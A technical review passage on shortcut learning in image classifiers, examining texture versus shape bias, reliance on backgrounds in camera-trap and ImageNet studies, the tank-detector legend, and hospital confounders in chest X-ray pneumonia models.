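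This does not settle the matter, because Jiang and colleagues changed the treatments as well as the scale. They replaced the edge-preserving filter with ordinary blur and the shuffling with warping. At one representative setting, before any matching for damage, four of the five networks already did worse under blur. Much of the reversal may therefore come from the new treatments. Blur also softens contours, so some of the loss they attribute to texture may be a loss of shape. The damage score also depends on hand-designed features, which may not be the ones a network uses.

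One of Burgert's results does not depend on the doses. The plain ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy when images were shuffled in a 6 by 6 grid, even though shuffling leaves the texture score at 1.00 and each piece is still about 37 pixels wide. BagNets can classify well from patches of about that size, but an ordinary ResNet-50 evidently needs more than the texture inside them. Some of the loss comes from the artificial edges between pieces. With an 8 by 8 grid, drawing those edges over an intact picture reduced accuracy to 54% of the original, while shuffling reduced it to 7%.

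### What counts as texture?

Part of the dispute is about what counts as "texture". Geirhos and colleagues counted crowded bottles as a texture, and Hermann and colleagues included any small unit that repeats across an image. By that definition, the little Fs that make up a large H are texture. Burgert and colleagues count the parts of an object as local shape, so they would presumably count the outline of each F as local shape too.

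Kim and colleagues define texture as a pattern that repeats and stays recognisable in patches of different sizes, as in a honeycomb, and shape as structure that doesn't repeat, whether it is a silhouette or a small distinctive part. They built a test from ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. The images show each cue in as pure a form as possible. The score is 1 divided by the correct class's rank among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so second place scores 1/2 and hundredth place scores 1/100.

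On this test, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score for the two cues. The corresponding figure on the cue-conflict images was 0.77. The two are hard to compare because Kim and colleagues selected classes for which both cues would be easy to recognise. The 0.49 reflects how well the network can use each cue when it is clear, and a network that uses both equally well can still classify by texture when they disagree.

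The rival accounts are closer than their titles suggest, because both involve small-scale evidence such as an eye, a beak or a patch of wrinkled skin. Both also fit the earlier finding by Baker and colleagues that VGG-19 recognised a camel with rearranged parts but failed when the outline had a jagged edge.

### Does shape bias make a network better?

Much of the interest in texture bias came from the hope that reducing it would make networks more robust. The edge-map experiment by Mummadi and colleagues counts against this. The edge-map network gave more shape answers than the ordinary network on cue-conflict images (46 out of 100, against 11), but it was less accurate on the 15 kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C (62.0%, against 64.7%). A network trained on stylised photographs was right 77.6% of the time on the same corruptions.

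In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training, which rules out architecture as an explanation. On three same-distribution tests, accuracy fell steadily as shape bias rose. Among networks with no adversarial training, shape bias had no significant link with accuracy on corrupted images, but it had a moderate link with accuracy on sketches, paintings and similar pictures, where the usual textures are missing.

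Adversarial training adds tiny changes to each training image, calculated to make the network fail. Networks trained this way followed a different pattern, doing best on sketches and on images altered in this way when their shape bias was near 50%. They differed only in the type and strength of the changes used in training, so the training, rather than the shape bias, may explain the pattern.

Hermann and colleagues had seemed to find the opposite for ordinary accuracy. Among 16 architectures trained in the same way, those with a higher shape bias were more accurate on ImageNet. Kim and colleagues reproduced both trends with the cue-conflict images, finding a negative link between shape bias and accuracy when they varied the training and a positive one when they varied the architecture. On their own test, accuracy rose with a network's ability to use either shape or texture. A better network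 may extract more shape and texture information, which would not show up in a ratio of one to the other.

Whether a preference for shape helps also depends on the task. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard network with one whose kernels sample pixels further apart, which favours shape. Accuracy on sketches rose from 54.5% to 57.6%, but accuracy on dog breeds fell from 71.5% to 45.0%. The wider spacing loses fine detail of every kind, so lost texture may not explain the whole drop.

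### Transformers and vision-language models

Newer models are less biased towards texture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model to answer questions about pictures. They showed each model the cue-conflict images with a list of the 16 categories and asked which described the image best. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, about 60% for a CLIP vision transformer and 96% for people. Results were similar for most models when they were asked for a short description instead.

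Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that combining vision with language changes which cues a model uses, but their comparison of 11 models with the image encoders inside them only weakly supports this. Shape bias was higher than the encoder's in five models and lower in six, and only four of the differences were statistically significant. Most of the preference for shape seems to come from the encoder. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved shape bias between 49% and 72%, and models were often easier to steer towards texture than towards shape.

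These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old, but work from 2026 on image encoders has had similar results. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in all six encoders they tested from two widely used families, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Jiang and colleagues found that transformers generally kept more accuracy than convolutional networks under both blur and warping.

The evidence suggests that the improvement comes from training rather than the transformer design. In Burgert's table, the plain vision transformer and the ResNet-50 with modern training have similar profiles, and CLIP's transformer does better than both on broken-up images. Training on more photographs is not enough by itself. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 that had learned from 100 million additional unlabelled images, and its shape bias was 21%, the same as the ordinary network's.

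### What survives of the original claim

The experimental result is solid. In three separate studies, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a shape bias of between 19% and 22% on the cue-conflict images. The same architecture can exceed 60% after training on altered photographs, so Sawada and colleagues are wrong to still assume that convolution makes a low shape bias inevitable.

Researchers have not settled whether such a network relies mainly on texture in everyday photographs, because the answer changes with the method used to remove each cue. The safest description is that it depends heavily on small-scale evidence, including surface patterns and small parts, and relies less than people do on how those parts fit together. Such evidence is a shortcut when the network has to recognise a sketch, but it may be the best cue in the picture for telling apart two breeds of dog with the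 same build.

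## How much do classifiers rely on the background?

The usual example of a classifier relying on the background is its failure to recognise a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through a commercial labelling service, ClarifAI, and printed the five highest-scoring labels for each. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the list began with "cow", "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, it was "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A third picture, also by the sea, got "mammal" but not "cow".

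This example is an illustration, not an experiment. The pictures differ in more than their backgrounds, and "cow" may have been the classifier's sixth guess for the beach picture. The paper's experiment is about wild animals.

### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

Biologists leave camera traps outdoors, where heat or movement triggers them. Each camera stays in one place, so its pictures all have nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses what to include. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 such cameras, with 15 classes of animal such as coyote and bobcat. They trained a convolutional network on images from ten locations, used one location for tuning, and tested the network on the other nine. They also tested it on new images from the ten training locations. The training images came from even dates and these test images from odd dates, so both covered the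 same seasons.

| Images | Error at training locations | Error at new locations | Difference in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 | 115% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 | 140% |

The background can help at a familiar location because each camera photographs a different mix of species. If one camera photographs mostly raccoons, a network that recognises the rocks in that camera's view can predict "raccoon" and usually be right. Recognising those rocks doesn't help at a new location. The overall mix of species was similar in the two tests, so differences in how common each species was probably don't explain the gap.

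Later papers often cite this result as proof that networks learn the background. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes a model that associates species with the backgrounds, vegetation and lighting of particular stations rather than with the animals. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) attributes the gap largely to the background that a fixed camera photographs repeatedly.

The cropped images don't support such a strong conclusion. Cropping removes most of the background, yet the error at new locations is still more than double the error at familiar ones, so other differences between locations must matter too. Some cameras used infrared and others a white flash, and animals pass at different distances and angles. One bobcat in an unfamiliar pose was classified as a raccoon even though the network was given only the crop. The gap does halve in percentage points, but cropping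 also enlarges the animal, which makes the task easier at all locations. Because a rectangular crop also keeps some scenery around the animal, we can't determine from this experiment exactly how much of the gap is due to background.

Training on more images from the same cameras improved accuracy at new locations only slightly. In a supplementary experiment with cropped images, accuracy there was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images and 83.4% with all of them. Models were better at finding animals at new locations than at identifying them, relative to their performance at familiar ones. A detector that draws boxes around animals scored about 77 out of 100 at familiar locations and 71 at new ones.

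Many current systems therefore detect the animal first and then classify the cropped image. Fergus cites a large comparison in which this raised a standard accuracy measure by around 25%. New locations are still a problem, some more than others. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026), BioCLIP 2, a large model for biological images, was tested without adaptation at 546 camera traps. It was over 90% accurate at 161 of them but only 50–80% accurate at another 162.

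Some of the most dramatic drops in accuracy are weak evidence about backgrounds in particular. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports that a version of CLIP trained on African camera-trap images fell from 84.77% accuracy on images from Africa to 16.17% on images from America. The species, lighting and landscape all differ between the two sets.

### Cutting objects out of ImageNet

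To isolate the background's effect, researchers have to change the background and leave the object alone. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with 370 ImageNet classes, which they grouped into nine: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. ImageNet supplies a box around the object in many of its photographs, and the program GrabCut traced the object's outline. They could then cover the object with a repeated strip of the surrounding background, or paste the object onto the background of another photograph.

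Backgrounds contain a lot of information about the class. Networks trained only on backgrounds classified 40–50% of the unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of this accuracy may come from the size of the covered area, which shows how big the object was.

A network trained on whole photographs may not use the information in the background. To measure how much it does, Xiao and colleagues compared accuracy on objects pasted onto a background from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto one from a random class. Pasting leaves the same cut edges in both sets, so the difference in accuracy should reflect the background's class. Networks trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate with random backgrounds.

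An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 96.2% of unaltered photographs, 82.3% of those given a new background from the same class, and 76.3% of those given a random background. The same-class images serve as the control, and compared with them, changing the background's class lowered accuracy by 6 points. Without that control, the effect would have appeared to be 20 points. The other 14 points came from pasting the object, together with any mismatch between it and its particular new scene.

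Networks trained only on the nine broad classes lost more accuracy, between 13 and 22 points (14.3 for ResNet-50). Xiao and colleagues tried to find out why training on all of ImageNet more than halves this drop, but left the question open. Dividing the nine classes more finely reduced the drop by 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes made no noticeable difference.

### The worst background for each object

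Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most damaging background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one of the many available backgrounds made the network answer with the background's class. A single success was enough for an object to count, so this figure is not the error rate for objects in odd places. A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes was still right on 75.6% of images with random backgrounds. Even the most effective insect background made the network label only about half of the other objects as insects.

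Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested a less extreme case, in which every object of a given kind gets the same kind of background. He used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find the pairing of eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background that gave the lowest accuracy. Other classifiers, tested on new photographs, averaged 50.3% accuracy over random pairings and 43.7% on that pairing.

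Aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of this drop. The effect of the background varied widely between objects. Compared with a plain grey background, a building lowered accuracy on aeroplanes by 51 points, and clouds lowered it by 4. None of the eight backgrounds changed accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. An average over many classes can therefore hide a few classes for which the classifier relies heavily on the background.

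### What does it cost to ignore the background?

If backgrounds are random during training, they no longer predict the class. The table compares the accuracy (in per cent) of two ResNet-50s from Xiao and colleagues' study, one trained on unaltered photographs and one on objects with random backgrounds.

| Test images | Trained on unaltered photographs | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
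| Unaltered photograph | 86.0 | 73.2 |
| New background, same class | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| New background, random class | 53.6 | 71.5 |
| Background only | 40.5 | 14.6 |

Training on random backgrounds removed nearly all of the dependence on the background, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by almost 13 points. Most of that loss seems to come from training on cut-and-pasted pictures. Another network in the study trained on objects pasted onto new backgrounds from the same class, so it could still use the background, but it reached only 75.0% on unaltered photographs. Ignoring the background may itself lower accuracy by only a couple of points.

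Among the ImageNet-trained networks that Xiao and colleagues compared, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to be better at classifying backgrounds alone. Accuracy on objects with random backgrounds rose even faster with ImageNet accuracy, so the loss from a misleading background tended to shrink. That loss was 13.6 points for the weakest network in their table, which had 67.9% accuracy on ImageNet, and 7.8 points for the strongest, which had 80.0%. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern for shape and texture, where better networks extracted more of both.

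### When is it a mistake to use context?

People use context too. Xiao and colleagues point out that a background may be necessary for recognising a blurred or distorted object, and a brown smudge in a meadow is indeed more likely to be a cow than the same smudge at sea. If the animal and the background provide independent evidence once the class is known, the correct way to combine them is to multiply odds:

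odds of a cow = odds before looking × evidence from the animal × evidence from the background

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the odds of a photo showing a cow are even before we look at it. A blurred shape favours "cow" by 3 to 1 and a meadow favours it by 10 to 1, so together they give odds of 30 to 1 in favour. If a beach favours "not a cow" by 50 to 1, the same blurred shape on a beach gives odds of about 17 to 1 against, and "not a cow" is the sensible answer. But a sharp image of the animal might favour "cow" by 10,000 to 1, which would leave odds of 200 to 1 in favour even on a beach. A classifier that misses this cow has either extracted too little information from the animal or given the beach too much weight.

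How much a classifier should rely on the background depends on where it is used. Biologists who plan to install cameras at new sites have a reason to remove the background cue, but this is unnecessary if they will only use the classifier at the original camera traps.

In ordinary photographs, the background helps much more often than it hurts. The network trained on unaltered photographs classified about 35% of the test images correctly in full but incorrectly once the object was pasted onto a random background. Xiao and colleagues say that these images require the background. That claim is too strong, because the new background may have misled the network and the pasting itself degraded the images. The background apparently led the network to the wrong answer in only about 3% of the unaltered photographs.

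Xiao and colleagues conclude that their networks appear to rely on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise the objects in most ImageNet pictures without help. That is plausible, but they didn't test people on the altered images, so there are no human results here directly comparable to those on texture in the previous sections. Psychological studies cited in *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) indicate that unexpected surroundings disrupt human recognition too.

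### The tank detector that learned the weather

The most famous story about a network that learned the background is much older than these studies, and it probably never happened. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, tell it as a "legend" from the early days of neural networks. In the story, the army trained a network to spot tanks half hidden behind trees. It did well on photographs held back from training but failed completely on new ones from the same woods. Someone eventually noticed that the original pictures with tanks were from a sunny day and those without tanks were from a cloudy day. Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story in a book the same year without calling it a legend.

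*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online investigation, collects more than twenty versions of the story. They differ on the decade, on whether the tanks were photographed in sun or cloud, and on whether the network had learned to detect shadows, the time of day or the way a lab developed the film. None leads back to a report of the experiment. *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post, adds that nobody has come forward to say they worked on it.

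The story may be based on a real project. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal and Randall's 1964 paper on the system does not mention the failure in the story, and Kanal later recalled that the system worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. A preliminary study for the project describes a filter that removes differences in overall brightness, which would have made that failure less likely.

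The weather explanation in the tank story may have come from an audience question. In an email quoted in the post *machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no record that anyone checked. The later reports were classified, so nobody can rule out such a failure, but there is no documented case. The classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow does exist, but its makers trained it badly on purpose.

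### Background reliance in newer models

Recent models are still sensitive to the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet scenes, filled the gaps and pasted in other objects, some from classes similar to the original object's and some from very different classes. They measured similarity by comparing the weights that ten trained classifiers assign to each class in their last layer.

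Accuracy fell steadily as object and scene became less related, by 9 to 19 points from one end of the scale to the other. All 35 models showed the decline. From the background alone, six models picked the right class out of 1,000 in an average of 13.3% of cases. For some backgrounds, mostly human environments rather than nature scenes, accuracy instead rose as the object became less related. The steady decline also depends on how Bersch and colleagues measured closeness, since distances based on a dictionary of word meanings or on CLIP's text encoder gave different curves.

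Some of the errors arose late in the network. Bersch and colleagues checked which class each of a vision transformer's patches pointed to. For some misclassified images, many patches pointed to the correct class but the final output was wrong. A rule that sometimes replaced the model's top answer with its second choice raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the images they had used to tune it. In most of the extra errors with unrelated backgrounds, however, few patches showed any sign of the object.

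How a model computes its answer can make it rely more on the background. A diffusion classifier uses an image generator to choose the label that best helps reconstruct the picture. With the background removed, such a classifier was 81.30% accurate in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), compared with 97.14% for the baseline classifier. The diffusion classifier's score adds up the reconstruction error over every pixel, so a large background can outweigh a small object.

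Classifiers can rely on the background even more when the task is to name an action. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) describes a test of CLIP on single frames from videos that show a person performing one action against the background of another. CLIP predicted the person's action in 4.32% of cases and the background's in 15.07%. When the background was a weather forecast set, it predicted "presenting weather forecast" 89% of the time. However, a single frame often shows little of what someone is doing, so the background may be the clearest evidence available.

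Models that answer questions about pictures make related mistakes. Li, Ling and colleagues took 50 yes-or-no questions about objects that fit their scenes, such as whether there is a bat on a baseball field. They kept the pictures and the correct answers but changed the objects. The "yes" questions were now about unexpected objects, such as a vehicle at the baseball field, and the "no" questions were about absent objects that would have fitted the scene, such as a sheep in a field with a cow. GPT-5's score, balanced across both answers, fell from 100 to about 61, where guessing gives about 50. Three smaller models fell from 96–98 to about 58.

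Li and colleagues argue that image quality can't explain the drop, since the pictures are the same. But the objects asked about are different, and an unexpected one may also be smaller or harder to see. In their full benchmark of 2,000 questions, every object that is present comes from the smaller half of the objects in its picture. GPT-5 scored 78.6 on this benchmark, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, scored 79.6.

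## What did the pneumonia model learn from hospital markers?

A chest X-ray carries traces of where it was taken, such as the make of the scanner, the way the hospital processes its files, and the text and markers in the corners. These traces can predict disease if one hospital sees sicker patients than another. The hospital is then a confounder, a factor linked both to how an image looks and to its label.

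Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They compared each network's performance on new images from the hospitals that supplied its training images (internal tests) with its performance on images from other hospitals (external tests).

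| | NIH Clinical Center | Mount Sinai | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Average age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| X-rays labelled as pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |

The pneumonia label was 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Part of this gap reflects real differences in how ill the patients were. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which technicians take to patients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images were of outpatients.

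Another part of the gap probably comes from the labels, which are based on radiologists' written reports. For Mount Sinai, a program labelled an image positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), compares the program's labels with people's labels on 122 reports. The program found 34 of the 41 reports that people had marked positive for pneumonia and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 81.

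The model was a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. Zech and colleagues used it to reproduce CheXNet, a 2017 pneumonia detector whose makers had reported its performance on NIH images. They trained one copy on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept all the Indiana images for external testing.

### A model that knows only the hospital

Giving every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one, without using the X-ray itself, produces an AUC of about 0.86. This rule gives a high score to 14,515 of the 15,868 positive images (0.915) and a low score to 110,767 of the 138,648 negative ones (0.799). When a score has only two values, the AUC is the average of these two fractions.

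Counting pairs shows why. If we pick one positive and one negative image at random, there are three possibilities:

| Where the two images come from | Share of pairs | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Positive from Mount Sinai, negative from NIH | 73.1% | correct |
| Positive from NIH, negative from Mount Sinai | 1.7% | wrong |
| Both from the same hospital | 25.2% | tie, counts as half |

The total is 0.731 + 0.252 ÷ 2 = 0.857. Zech and colleagues tried the same rule on their pooled test images, which have a slightly different mix, and got 0.861. A rule can therefore reach an AUC that would look respectable in a medical paper without using any information about the patient's lungs. Within either hospital, the rule gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5 and it couldn't help a doctor decide which of two Mount Sinai patients is more likely to be ill.

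### Inside and outside the training hospitals

The table gives the AUC of the three trained networks, with 95% confidence intervals for Indiana.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 (0.745–0.885) |

Each network trained on a single hospital's images did significantly worse at the other training hospital than at its own. Neither did significantly worse at Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 positive images, so the study could easily have missed a moderate drop.

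The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, well above its AUC within either hospital. This is possible because three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test compare patients from different hospitals. Suppose the network ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and used signs of disease only to order patients within a hospital. The pairs within Mount Sinai make up 18.4% of the total and those within NIH 6.8%, so its pooled AUC would be

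0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.929

This is almost exactly the reported figure. The match doesn't prove that the network worked this way, because Mount Sinai's patients may also have had more obvious signs of disease. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images couldn't have learned how the two hospitals' pneumonia rates differ, yet it reached 0.862 on the pooled test.

Zech and colleagues stress that the network's AUC fell from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 at Indiana, a statistically significant drop. But 0.815 is slightly higher than its AUC within either of the hospitals it was trained on, so the drop reflects a misleading pooled score rather than worse performance at a new hospital. Adding the Indiana images to the pooled test didn't reveal the problem, since the AUC was still high, at 0.934.

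When the cut-off was set to catch 95% of the positive images in each test, the joint network correctly cleared 70.6% of the negative images in the pooled test but only 23.0% at Indiana. A hospital that bought the system because of the pooled result could therefore get far more false alarms than it expected.

### Changing only the gap between hospitals

The three hospitals differ in many ways besides how common pneumonia is. To isolate the effect of differences in pneumonia prevalence, Zech and colleagues built five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and it was equally common in men and women, but they varied the share of cases from each hospital. Each network's internal test data had the same split as its training cohort.

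The third column of the table is the AUC of the hospital-only rule, calculated from the intended percentages.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital-only AUC | Internal AUC | External AUC (Indiana) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 (0.885–0.914) | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 (0.839–0.882) | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 (0.707–0.772) | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
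| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 (0.778–0.836) | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 (0.826–0.871) | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

Internal AUC rose from 0.739 in the balanced cohort to 0.899 in the cohort with the most Mount Sinai pneumonia cases, and it also rose when the extra cases were at NIH. Increases in both situations, with narrow confidence intervals around the scores, are strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

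The evidence that this harmed the networks at Indiana is weaker. External AUC fell from 0.732 to 0.641, and all four unbalanced networks scored below the balanced one. But the intervals for the external scores overlap heavily, and the study's significance tests compare each network's internal score with its own external score, not one network's Indiana score with another's.

A second controlled experiment showed more clearly that shortcuts can worsen performance. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) studied 1,296 patients who had developed acute respiratory failure at one large hospital. Networks could recognise a patient's sex (AUC 0.96) and age group (above 0.90) from a single X-ray. The researchers then selected training images so that heart failure was associated with being over 63. A network trained on these images in the standard way had an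 AUC of only 0.66 (0.54–0.77) for heart failure in patients among whom age and heart failure were not linked. A different training method reached 0.84 (0.73–0.92) with the same skewed images, so the images did contain usable signs of heart failure.

### The metal token

Technicians place a small metal token, usually an L or an R, on or beside the patient to mark the side of the body. Its style and position vary between hospitals. The well-known picture of a network responding to this token comes from the study by Zech and colleagues. It shows a separate network that they had trained to identify the hospital, not their pneumonia detector.

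This second network correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.6%). To find out which parts of an image it used, Zech and colleagues divided the output of its last convolutional layer into a grid of 7 by 7 regions and calculated which hospital each region indicated. The token had a particularly strong influence in some images. But in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions each indicated NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such regions.

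Cropping out the token would therefore not hide the hospital. However, the grid overstates how widely the evidence is spread, because each region of a late layer also takes in information from the surrounding image. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, avoided this problem by giving networks only the centre of each X-ray. They used four public collections: the NIH images, MIMIC from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and PadChest from Spain. A network given a patch of 8 by 8 pixels could distinguish MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images 99.6% of the time. It identified the exact collection 73.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The centre of a chest X-ray contains no corner marker, so the networks must have used something else, such as scanner noise or the way a hospital compresses its files.

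In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) covered the lungs in PadChest images, rather than the markers, with a black rectangle. Networks trained on what remained still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident who looked at images without lungs found only 2 of the 35 cases of disease in them, so the networks probably used cues that doctors don't.

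These cues did not seem to work elsewhere. On NIH images, the network trained with the lungs covered had an AUC of 0.52 for pneumonia, compared with 0.62 for a network trained on complete PadChest images. However, the lungs were visible in the NIH images, and some of the first network's failure may be due to that change.

Even when a network seems to use a technical cue, it can be hard to say which one. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the output of successive layers of MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text. In the PadChest dataset, a collapsed lung was about eight times as common in training images from one make of scanner as from another. Classifiers trained on early layers were already confident, which in earlier experiments had been a sign of a cue spread over the whole image, such as scanner noise.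 But images from one of the scanners also have an "R" in the corner, and the researchers could not tell which cue was responsible. Their test set had only four images of a collapsed lung from that scanner.

### Two departments in one hospital

Training and using a network at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem, because departments can differ too. Zech and colleagues trained another network to tell whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. It correctly classified all 5,805 ward images and all 449 emergency department images in the test.

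The researchers looked through the images afterwards and found out why. The wards used Konica Minolta scanners and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The Fujifilm images had distinctive text on them and were stored with inverted colours, so air looked white. The team hadn't noticed these differences before the network's perfect score.

Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the department could help predict it, but only slightly. A rule that rated every ward patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every emergency patient would have an AUC of only about 0.51, because the rates are similar and more than nine in ten of these images came from the wards. A cue can therefore be extremely easy to detect but nearly useless as a shortcut. The hospital was a dangerous shortcut in the pooled data because it was both easy to detect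 and strongly linked to the label.

### Did the model learn anything about pneumonia?

The study has become a standard example of shortcut learning, and people often overstate its results when retelling it. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that the model combined the hospital's identity with its pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all". Mahmood (2021) describes a pneumonia system that failed at new hospitals and had unexpectedly learned to identify the metal tokens. This description treats the pneumonia detector and the network trained to name the hospital as one system.

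The within-hospital results show that the model did learn about pneumonia. Knowing the hospital doesn't help rank two patients from the same one, yet the joint network had an AUC of 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The networks trained at those hospitals alone had AUCs of 0.802 and 0.750. Pooling the data gave the joint network a shortcut, but it could still rank patients within each hospital about as well as the single-hospital networks.

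It also had a higher AUC at Indiana (0.815) than the single-hospital networks (0.756 and 0.725), but the confidence intervals overlap too much to show a real improvement.

The network trained on the most unbalanced of the engineered cohorts still used more than the hospital to predict pneumonia. AUC is calculated from pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. If the test images followed the intended percentages, both patients were from Mount Sinai in about 47% of these pairs. To reach its overall AUC of 0.899, the network needed an AUC of at least 0.78 on the Mount Sinai pairs, even if it ranked every other pair correctly.

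But a good score within a hospital doesn't prove that a network relies on the lungs. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post about the preprint by one of the researchers, shows heatmaps from a network trained on NIH images to diagnose disease. For one patient with an enlarged heart, the network gave weight to the heart, but also to the word "PORTABLE" and a side marker. For one patient with signs of pneumonia in the right lung, the strongest evidence came from the lower edges of the picture, and two of the most suspicious areas of the lung counted against pneumonia. The network still ranked this image in the top 3% for pneumonia risk.

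These heatmaps show only a few selected images, and heatmaps are an uncertain guide to what a network uses. They do suggest that networks trained to diagnose disease responded to markers, as in the popular version of the story, but used them as signs of a particular scanner within one hospital system. The NIH collection doesn't record which X-rays were portable, so the researchers couldn't check how much this cue contributed.

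External testing might also fail to reveal that a network relies on signs of a portable scanner. Doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so the cue might work at new hospitals too. The network's output would then mostly repeat what doctors already knew when they ordered the X-ray. The same applies to chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Portable scanners can't easily explain the joint network's result at Indiana, though, because all the patients there were outpatients. The network had most likely learned some real signs of pneumonia and had also learned to use the hospital as a cue.

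### Does adding hospitals help?

An obvious response to poor external results is to train on images from more hospitals. Compton and colleagues tested this in 108 comparisons, using their four collections and nine labels (seven diseases, "any disease" and "no finding"). In each comparison, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second, then tested both networks on new images from both collections.

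The measure was worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in whichever group the network is least accurate on. Two hospitals give four groups, the patients with and without the disease at each hospital. Adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included patients from that hospital.

The pattern of errors suggests that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. If a disease is more common at hospital A, a rule that predicts the disease from the hospital alone is right about sick patients at A and healthy patients at B, and wrong about the rest. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose in the groups that this rule gets right and fell in the groups that it gets wrong. Extra data nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but seldom with pneumonia, perhaps because pneumonia is harder to see, which makes the hospital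 more useful to the network.

Worst-group accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on a fixed cut-off, which may explain why this decline seems to conflict with the joint network's good result at Indiana. Adding a hospital where a disease is rare can lower all of a network's scores, putting more sick patients below the cut-off even if the ranking stays the same. Worst-group accuracy was very low to begin with, at a median of 0.16 for pneumonia, so some of the decline may reflect the cut-off rather than the shortcut.

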